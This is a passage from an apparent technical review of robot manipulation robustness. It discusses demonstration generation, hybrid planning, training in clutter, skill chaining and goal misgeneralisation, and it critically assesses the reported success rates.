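Fei and colleagues reduced the effort of collecting demonstrations by reusing those from LIBERO. They altered the scenes, had the simulated arm repeat the recorded movements, and kept the attempts that still succeeded. This produced more than 20,000 demonstrations with added objects and image noise, and with new camera positions, lighting, backgrounds and instructions. They trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on these demonstrations and tested it on LIBERO-Plus.

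| Kind of change | Before | After | Gain in points | In the new training data? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | 37.2 | Yes |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 10.7 | Yes |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 8.9 | Added objects only |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 8.6 | No |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | 4.8 | Yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 2.9 | Yes |
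| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 2.2 | Yes |

Replaying a recorded movement works well when only the camera position changes, because the movement still reaches the target. If the target has moved, the replayed movement misses it. Fei and colleagues couldn't reliably generate demonstrations with moved targets, so they left them out. They also kept only successful attempts, which probably removed most scenes in which an added object blocked the arm. The remaining demonstrations can teach a policy to ignore a bottle beside its path, but not to go around one in its way.

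Even the 8.9-point gain on layout may have little to do with the added objects. Success from new starting poses rose by almost as much, although the new data contained no such poses, so some of the improvement seems to be general. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The standard OpenVLA-OFT, which has a separate model for each LIBERO suite, already scored 74.2% on layout without the new data.

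### Moving the demonstration with the object

Garrett, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024) developed *SkillMimicGen*, a way to generate demonstrations for objects that have moved. They observed that the hard parts of a task are often the short stretches where the robot touches something. A planner can easily move a cup through empty space, but grasping its handle is harder to program and more useful to learn from a person.

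A person performs the task a few times, and someone marks the start and end of each contact segment, such as grasping a coffee pod or inserting it into the machine. The program stores each segment as a series of gripper positions relative to the object and discards the travel between segments. In a new scene, it locates the object and shifts and rotates the segment to match. A motion planner finds a collision-free route to the start of the segment, and the arm carries out the segment. The program repeats this for each remaining segment and keeps the resulting demonstration only if the arm completes the task.

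The shift can be written as one equation. Let T_O be the object's position and orientation in the original demonstration, T_O′ its position and orientation in the new scene, and T_A a recorded target for the gripper. The new target is

$$T_{A'} = T_{O'}\,T_O^{-1}\,T_A$$

Each T is a matrix that combines a rotation and a shift. The product of the last two terms gives the gripper's position relative to the object, and the first term places it at the object's new location. If a cup has moved 20 cm and turned 30 degrees, the whole grasping motion shifts and turns with it.

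An earlier program, MimicGen, shifts recorded segments in the same way but joins them with straight lines, which can run through objects in between. Garrett and colleagues compared the two programs by placing a large obstacle near the centre of the table. On Square D1, a version of a task in which the arm fits a square nut onto a peg, MimicGen produced a usable demonstration in 4.0% of 200 attempts and SkillMimicGen in 62.5%. In three other tests with an obstacle, MimicGen's success rate was at most 16.5%, while SkillMimicGen's was between 49% and 72%.

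These are data-generation rates, which can be very different from a trained policy's success rate. For the hardest version of a longer coffee-making task, Garrett and colleagues added noise to the positions where each contact segment began. Only 0.6% of attempts then produced a usable demonstration, but a policy trained on the resulting data succeeded 84% of the time. A low generation rate mostly means more computing time. They compared trained policies on 18 task versions, none of which included the obstacle, so the jump from 4.0% to 62.5% doesn't show how well a policy would learn to avoid one.

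The generated demonstrations seem to be good. Garrett and colleagues generated 200 demonstrations from ten human ones, which took a person less than four minutes per task to collect. Collecting 200 by hand took 37 to 71 minutes. On all four tasks they compared, policies trained on generated demonstrations scored within 10 points of those trained on human ones.

### Planning the travel at run time

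A robot can also combine learning and planning while it performs a task. In Garrett and colleagues' hybrid policies, a learned component predicts where the next contact should begin. A planner moves the arm there, and a learned policy then controls the arm until another component detects that the contact is finished.

The table shows average success on six simulated tasks, each with three ranges of starting positions. Garrett and colleagues trained each policy on demonstrations from the same range they tested it on.

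| Policy | Narrow range | Wider range | Widest range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary policy, MimicGen data | 88% | 58% | 32% |
| Hybrid policy that predicts where to start from camera images | 92% | 64% | 62% |
| Hybrid policy that also receives object positions | 93% | 82% | 74% |

The three policies performed about equally well when objects barely moved, but the ordinary policy did much worse than the other two when objects moved over the widest range. This makes sense because, if a planner covers the distance to the cup, the learned part faces much the same problem wherever the cup stands.

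The ordinary policy had different training data as well as no planner, so the comparison doesn't show how much the planner contributed. The 32% average includes a zero for a task version on which MimicGen produced no demonstrations, and without that version it would be 38%. Each of the underlying rates is a policy's best result over several evaluations, so the rates are all probably a little too high.

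Learning where to start over a wide area also takes a lot of data. On the widest version of the square-nut task, the hybrid policy that relies on images succeeded 4% of the time after training on 200 generated demonstrations, 52% after 1,000 and 72% after 5,000.

The planner needs information that a robot may not have. In simulation, it had the exact shapes of all the obstacles. On a real arm, it worked from the points recorded by a depth camera, so the arm could still hit an obstacle hidden from the camera. Someone also has to specify the order of the contacts in advance, so a hybrid policy could fetch a cup from a drawer only if opening the drawer was listed as a step.

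Planning may also explain why TiPToP beat the learned policies in Guru and colleagues' tests in cluttered homes. But its planning depends on identifying the object to pick up and locating everything else. Both are harder when objects hide one another, which could be why TiPToP also performed worse as clutter increased.

A simpler idea is to erase distractors from the camera image before the policy receives it. This could stop an arm from picking up an orange instead of a carton of orange juice, if the erasing program could tell them apart. But erasing wouldn't be enough when objects block the arm's path, because the policy can't steer around a bottle that is missing from its input. A planner would have to use the original image to prevent collisions.

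### Training in clutter

Even creating a crowded scene is difficult. The usual method is to place objects at random and reject arrangements in which they overlap or fall over. In *ClutterGen*, Jia and Chen (2024) found that this gave a stable arrangement of ten objects on a small table at most 2% of the time.

Their own program uses reinforcement learning to learn to add one object at a time. After each placement, a simulator checks whether the object slides, topples or hits something. If it does, the program gets up to five attempts and can use the object's earlier movements to choose a better position. The program produced stable arrangements of all ten objects between 87% and 99% of the time, depending on the objects. It can also place a mug on a book, whereas RoboPRO's rule keeps the added objects at least 5 cm apart.

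Jia and Chen used 5,000 examples from this program to train a policy that chooses where to put an object down on a crowded table. It chose a stable position 91% of the time in simulation and succeeded in 72% of 50 attempts on a real arm. The policy chooses only the final position, and a conventional planner moves the arm there. The results are therefore good evidence that generated clutter can teach a robot where to put things, but they don't show whether it helps a policy find or grasp an object.

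In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli and colleagues tested how clutter in the training data affects a complete movement. For each of the four skills, they added 45 demonstrations with distractors to the original 42 tidy ones, then fine-tuned π0 again and repeated the tests on the real arm.

| Share of attempts | Tidy demonstrations | Tidy and cluttered demonstrations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success | 47% | 65% |
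| Success with no collision | 33% | 48% |
| Collision with a distractor | 38% | 27% |
| Failure to grasp the target | 29% | 23% |

Rasouli and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that extra demonstrations reduce some effects of clutter more than others, though the conclusion may be right. They base it on success rising by 18 points while failed grasps fell by only 6. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because failed grasps were already less common than failures overall. The added demonstrations eliminated 34% of all failures, 29% of collisions and 21% of failed grasps. With 216 attempts per policy, the drop in failed grasps could be due to chance.

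The second policy was also trained on about twice as many demonstrations, so some of its improvement may have come from the extra demonstrations rather than the clutter. But RoboPRO's comparison, which kept the number of demonstrations fixed, suggests that clutter in the training data helped here too.

Rasouli and colleagues doubt that more data alone will be enough, because the gain from extra demonstrations was limited even in a controlled setting with fixed types of distractors. That seems too pessimistic given how small the experiment was. An 18-point gain from 180 more is substantial, and they didn't test whether a few hundred beyond that would add to it.

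### Separating the object from the action

Another approach is to change how the model uses its inputs. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2026) splits each command into an object and a skill, such as "banana" and "rotate 90 degrees". The paper's model, w²VLA, uses the object's name to find where to act and the skill's name to determine what to do there.

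To find the object, w²VLA uses a vision-language model that stays frozen during training, so learning to move the arm can't damage its ability to recognise things. This model turns the object's name into a list of numbers, e, and each patch j of the camera image into a similar list, vⱼ. The dot product of the two is high when the patch matches the name. The weight of each patch in a heat map of the object's location is then

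$$m_j = \frac{\exp(v_j \cdot e/\zeta)}{\sum_k \exp(v_k \cdot e/\zeta)}$$

The weights add up to 1, and a small ζ of 0.05 concentrates them on the best matches. The policy receives this heat map first and the skill second. It also receives detailed image features, but Tsagkas and colleagues hid these at random half of the time during training, because the policy could otherwise learn to rotate anything that looks like a carrot.

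An experiment on a real arm tested whether π0.5 and w²VLA could apply an action learned with one object to another. In one of four pairs of tasks, the arm learned to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 cm, from 16 demonstrations of each, and then had to rotate the banana. π0.5 usually went to the right object but repeated the action it had learned with that object, so it moved the banana back. Across the four pairs, both models scored about 95% on the familiar combinations, but on the swapped ones π0.5 scored 38.2% and w²VLA scored 91.7%. Choosing the right object earned a third of the marks, so π0.5 scored only slightly higher than a robot that always chose the right object but performed the wrong action.

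Swapping the skills changes the goal rather than the scene. When Tsagkas and colleagues changed the scene by adding three to five distractors to the table, w²VLA's score on the familiar combinations fell by 16.6 points. The arm's movements became less accurate, even though the heat maps still highlighted the right object and the arm attempted the right skill every time. It made proper contact with the target in only 66.7% of attempts, down from 100%, and failures included closing the gripper in mid-air.

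The results on LIBERO-Plus support the same conclusion. w²VLA succeeded in 88.6% of attempts in the original scenes. Rewording the instructions did not lower this rate, but that is weak evidence of robustness because a separate language model converts each reworded instruction into the same fixed command before the policy receives it. In altered layouts, w²VLA's success rate fell by 21.3 points to 67.3%. The rate for π0.5 fell by only about 11 points, to 86.0%, but that model is nearly 60 times larger and had extensive pretraining on robot data. The rate for OTTER, which is similar in size to w²VLA and uses the same frozen vision-language model, fell by 24.9 points, so w²VLA's separation of the object from the action gave little extra protection against new layouts.

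w²VLA lost 21.3 points even though it didn't have to find the target in this test. Some of LIBERO's objects look nothing like their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box), so Tsagkas and colleagues supplied the objects' outlines from the simulator. Even with the right location in every image, the policy often failed, possibly because it had trouble converting a position in the image into an arm movement. Its success rate fell to 9.8% with a moved camera, which supports this explanation because the same image position no longer corresponded to the same place on the table. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using depth information to give the policy the target's location in three dimensions.

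### Do the gains carry over to scenes from elsewhere?

If the same program generates both the training and the test scenes, a policy can score well by learning patterns specific to that program. Fei and colleagues used different distractors, textures and lighting settings for training and testing, but generated both sets with the same program. Their training cameras also differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so the 37-point gain for new camera positions may partly reflect training on very similar views. Their layout score has the same weakness, because the added objects followed the same placement rules in both sets.

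Garrett and colleagues moved some of their policies from simulation to a real arm, which had to fit two nuts onto two pegs. The hybrid policy's success rate fell from 92% to 35%, while the policy trained on MimicGen data fell from 72% to zero. The hybrid approach carried over better, but the policies received the objects' positions once, at the start, and no camera images after that, so the experiment didn't test vision in a new scene.

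The real tables in Jia and Chen's tests didn't come from their generator, and the arrangements were new to the policy. But they had already scanned the everyday objects on the tables for use in simulation, so the 72% measures robustness to new arrangements more than to new objects. Rasouli and colleagues also changed the distractors and their arrangement between training and testing, but the same team set up the training and test scenes in one laboratory.

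Phone2Proc offers the strongest evidence that training in generated scenes can carry over to real rooms. Its generated scenes took their layout of walls and large furniture from a scan of the rooms used for testing. Those rooms also had lighting and window views that the scan hadn't recorded, and objects that ProcTHOR couldn't generate, such as whiteboards and a bicycle. The robot still succeeded twice as often as it did without the tailored training. But because the layout came from the test rooms, the result doesn't show how well the robot would do in a home it had never trained for.

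## Why does robust skill learning matter for generalisation?

A long task is a sequence of shorter skills, and each skill changes the scene in which the next one begins. A skill that works only from a tidy start therefore limits every plan that uses it. In tests on a humanoid robot, most chains of skills failed more often than expected from the success rates of the separate skills. But a robot that always works in the same place needs much less robustness, and training it just for that place may take fewer resources.

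### Skills as parts of longer tasks

To make tea, a robot might open a cupboard, take out a cup, put it on the counter, close the cupboard and pour. Most of these skills are also useful for laying a table or clearing up. Zheng and colleagues build longer Minecraft tasks similarly, by joining atomic tasks with "and", "or" and "then". With only 20 skills there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five. Most would be pointless, but even the useful ones are too many to demonstrate separately, so a general robot has to reuse the skills it has learned.

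If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before it, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete a five-step task 77% of the time. If clutter lowered its success rate to 80% per step, it would complete the task only 33% of the time, so a 15-point drop on each step would become a drop of about 45 points on the whole task. To complete 90% of its five-step tasks, it would need to succeed at each step about 98% of the time.

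This calculation assumes that any failed step ends the task. If the robot could detect each failure and retry once with the same chance of success, the success rate per step would rise from 0.80 to 0.96, and a five-step task would succeed 82% of the time. Retrying helps much less if the first attempt has knocked the cup over.

### Are the steps independent?

The exact rule for a chain is

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_n \mid S_1,\ldots,S_{n-1})$$

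where Sₖ means that step k succeeds. Each later term is the success rate from the scenes that earlier steps leave behind. The simple calculation replaces it with the success rate from the skill's usual starting scenes, which can be too high or too low.

A robot's success rate on a long task can be estimated by multiplying its average success rate for each step. This estimate is too high if earlier steps leave unfamiliar scenes, and it can be too low if failures are concentrated in certain homes. Suppose a robot succeeds at every step in half of all homes and at 60% of steps in the other half. Its average is 80%, which gives an estimate of 33% for five-step tasks, but it actually completes about 54%. In the difficult homes it completes only 8%.

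RoboPRO partly tests whether the steps of a longer task succeed independently. Li and colleagues found that π0.5's success rate was 21 percentage points lower on tasks that combine two to four skills than on single-skill tasks. Together with its overall average, this implies rates of about 50% and 71%. If each step succeeded independently 71% of the time, two steps would both succeed about 50% of the time, and longer sequences would succeed less often, so the drop is not evidence against independence. The drop may be no larger than this because Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on demonstrations of the complete multi-step tasks, which included the scenes that each step leaves for the next.

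Collisions also increased, from 19% of single-skill attempts to 32% of multi-step ones. Successful attempts with a collision stayed at 9% of all attempts, while failed attempts with a collision rose from 10% to 23%. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra collisions come from failing attempts rather than from chaining itself. But fewer of the multi-step attempts succeeded, so the share of successes that involved a collision rose from about 13% to 18%. The figures also don't separate collisions that caused a failure from those that happened after the attempt had already gone wrong.

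Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (*Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, 2026) provide a better test because they measured the same skills alone and in chains. Their system, HALO, learned each skill from its own set of simulated episodes, and a vision-language model then chose which skill to use next. Each prediction below is the product of the separate skills' success rates.

| Chain | Predicted, simulation | Actual, simulation | Predicted, real robot | Actual, real robot |
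|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Go through a door, walk to an object | 89% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Crouch under an obstacle, sit on a chair | 80% | 73% | 85% | 60% |
| Crouch, walk to a box, push it | 87% | 64% | 81% | 50% |

All three chains fell short in simulation, where each had 500 attempts. The real robot made only ten attempts at each chain, so its results are much less certain.

In the simulated door chain, the robot got through the door 85% of the time, compared with 91% when that was the whole task. No earlier step could have caused this difference, so it may reflect the choice of scenes or errors by the vision-language model. After getting through, the robot reached the object 83% of the time, compared with 98% when it started from its usual positions. Hu and colleagues explain that the robot sometimes came out facing away from the object. In the real robot's longest chain, three of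 the five failures began with the robot's head turned away from the box, and other objects then distracted it.

Success at one step can also depend on doing the step that usually comes before it. In MCU's plain scenes, VPT (RL) scored 0.90 at making a crafting table from scratch but only 0.50 at the basic crafting-table task, whose scene should supply the materials. Training rewarded VPT (RL) for working towards diamonds from the start of the game, so already having the wood may have been less familiar.

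### Making one step fit the next

A chain of skills works reliably only if each skill can start from the scenes in which the previous one ends. One way to achieve this is to train each skill from a wider range of scenes, but Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* that this range has to grow as the chain gets longer. They instead trained each skill to end in a narrower range of scenes that suited the next skill. With this method, their simulated robot learned two furniture-assembly tasks on which earlier skill-chaining methods had failed.

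A robot can also correct the effects of one step before starting the next. In *Don't Drop the BATON*, Xu, Shang and Ferrara (2026) use a language model to direct a VLA without retraining it. Before each step, their system, BATON, checks whether the scene meets a written starting condition. If opening a drawer has left the wrist turned, for example, the system turns it back before the next reach. It also chooses how to perform a step to suit the next one, such as grasping an object in a way that leaves room to put it down.

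On 26 simulated household tasks, BATON completed 63.5% of attempts. A system with the same VLA and language model, but without BATON's step-by-step practice or memory of transitions, completed 23.1%. Removing any one of BATON's three kinds of transition memory lowered its success by an average of 39%, so the gain didn't come only from practising the steps separately. This is good evidence that managing transitions can partly make up for fragile skills. It works only when the robot can recognise the problem and correct it, which is easier if its wrist is turned the wrong way than if it has spilled tea.

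Xu and colleagues also point out that π0.5 completed 38.7% of the stages in these tasks but only 21.5% of the tasks. They take this gap as a sign that the transitions cause the failures. The gap is weak evidence for this, because a policy can complete some stages of a task and still fail the task, and the benchmark also tests memory.

### Why one layout cannot show that a skill exists

Suppose an arm lifts a cup from the same spot in 50 attempts out of 50. It may have learned to find and grasp cups, or it may have stored one movement. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the result on the odds between these explanations:

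$$\frac{P(\text{skill} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{stored} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{skill})}{P(\text{stored})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{skill})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{stored})}$$

Both explanations predict 50 successes, so the last fraction is about 1 and the odds barely change. Another thousand attempts from the same spot wouldn't help. If someone moves the cup by 20 cm, an arm with the skill might succeed 90% of the time and an arm with a stored movement 2%. A single success would then multiply the odds in favour of the skill by 45.

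Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, make a broader argument about VLAs. They divide what a policy does into understanding the scene and instruction, and choosing a movement that suits physical conditions such as weight, friction and shape. Many researchers interpret higher success rates as evidence that knowledge from images and text carries over to physical action. Chen and colleagues write this assumption as

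$$\pi(a \mid z_{\text{sem}}, z_{\text{phys}}) \approx \pi(a \mid z_{\text{sem}})$$

Here z_sem is the model's understanding of the scene and the instruction, and z_phys is the physical information it would need. The assumption is that z_sem is enough to choose the action a. Success rates can't test this, because a policy may succeed by understanding the task, by handling its physics well or because the test resembles its training. Failures are just as ambiguous, because a success rate counts choosing the wrong object the same as failing to control the right one. RT-2 sometimes failed in the second way, as when it approached the correct pen but the pen rolled away.

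Chen and colleagues add that an object missing from the robot's demonstrations may still have appeared in the model's pretraining images, so success with a "new" object doesn't show where the ability came from. Benchmarks also give only instructions that the robot can carry out, so they can't test whether robot training has damaged the underlying model's ability to recognise an impossible request.

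One proposed remedy is to vary the meaning of the task while keeping the physical conditions fixed, and then do the reverse. A suggested test is to ask for "the heavier cup", because weight isn't visible. But a robot facing two identical-looking cups would have to lift both to compare them, so the test would also measure whether it explores. Moving a cup doesn't separate the two abilities either, because the robot has to both find the cup and work out a new reach.

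Emukpere and colleagues recorded whether the arm approached the named object as well as whether it grasped it, which already separates many errors in choosing the object from errors in movement. Chen and colleagues are therefore right about success rates but go too far in concluding that current tests cannot separate these abilities.

### A lost skill or the wrong goal?

An agent in a new scene may stop acting sensibly, or it may act competently towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the second failure goal misgeneralisation. Its main example is CoinRun, in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but usually ignored the coin and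 went to the end.

The training levels had varied terrain and enemies, which taught the agent to get through new levels but did nothing to separate "get the coin" from "go right". Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A small range isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region in one corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

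Success rates can also make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of each level collected it in 59% of test levels. The baseline agent collected it in 56%, so most of the coins the first agent collected were probably on its route anyway.

Langosco and colleagues define the difference by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and

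$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. The right side is the path's probability under a range of fixed rules for acting that have no goal. They checked the definition on constructed paths through a small grid. A path that led to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. When the start had moved and the path got stuck, the probability was 7%. The calculation is impractical in complex environments, as they acknowledge, but changing the start and the goal separately is easy.

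If a robot arm reaches for a cup's old position after the cup has moved, it may be heading for that position or replaying an old movement. Moving only the cup can't show which, because both end in the same place. Changing the arm's starting position can distinguish them. An arm heading for the old position would correct its path, while one replaying a movement would miss that position by roughly the distance its start had moved.

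Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to do far more harm than an incompetent agent, which can only cause accidents. The difference is smaller for a household robot arm, because an accident with a kettle can also cause serious harm.

### Which failure did the Minecraft agent show?

GROOT opened the chest instead of using the bed, which looks more like goal misgeneralisation than a lost skill, because it performed the right action on the wrong object. Leaving the house is more ambiguous, since GROOT could have been searching or wandering.

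The definition above depends only on behaviour, so the chest case could count as goal misgeneralisation whether GROOT had learned to use the nearest object or had failed to recognise a bed indoors. But these explanations need different remedies, and testing GROOT in three scenes would help show which one is right, or whether it failed to search instead.

| Explanation | Open plain, chest nearer than bed | House with only a bed, in view | House with only a bed, out of view |
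|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the nearest object | Uses the chest | Uses the bed | Uses the bed if it searches |
| Fails to recognise beds indoors | Uses the bed | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| Fails to search | Uses the bed | Uses the bed | Usually fails |

A tester should vary GROOT's starting position in each scene and run enough attempts to estimate how often each outcome occurs. As in CoinRun, the tester also needs a baseline. Removing the bed and counting how often GROOT still walks to the spot where the bed was would show how many successes could be luck.

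### When is a specialised robot enough?

A robot in a fixed work cell may never need most of this robustness. If a clamp holds each part in the same place and a guard keeps other objects out, a stored movement may be enough. Engineers can also design the cell so that each step leaves the next part in the position the robot is programmed for.

Homes can't be tightly controlled, but a robot can train for a particular home. Phone2Proc doubled a mobile robot's success rate by training it on altered versions of the place where it would work. Hu and colleagues cite a result in which a brief video scan cost one-fifteenth as much as collecting demonstrations by remote control. That is a good reason to scan a known site rather than collect demonstrations there, but it isn't a reason to prefer scanning to general training in simulation, which also avoids remote control.

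HALO is good evidence that training in more scenes helps a skill generalise to new ones. Hu and colleagues changed only the number of simulated training scenes, then tested how often the robot could sit on a chair in new simulated homes. The success rate was 43% after training in one scene, 64% after 10, 81% after 100 and 84% after 1,000, so most of the benefit came from the first hundred scenes. On the real robot, the full system succeeded in 91% of 360 single-skill attempts across six unscanned homes. But the training data contained only ten different instructions, so HALO generalised across homes much more than across goals.

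Training on more varied scenes doesn't seem to reduce performance in familiar ones. In RoboPRO, π0.5 did no worse in tidy scenes when Li and colleagues replaced half of its tidy demonstrations with cluttered ones.

The cheaper approach probably depends on the number of sites. Generating HALO's training data took 48 hours on 250 high-end graphics processors, and training added to that. The expense would be hard to justify for a robot that will spend years in one flat, where a ten-minute scan and a short training run might be enough. A company selling the same robot to ten thousand homes could spread the cost of general training over all of them, whereas scanning would require ten thousand visits and a separate model for each home.
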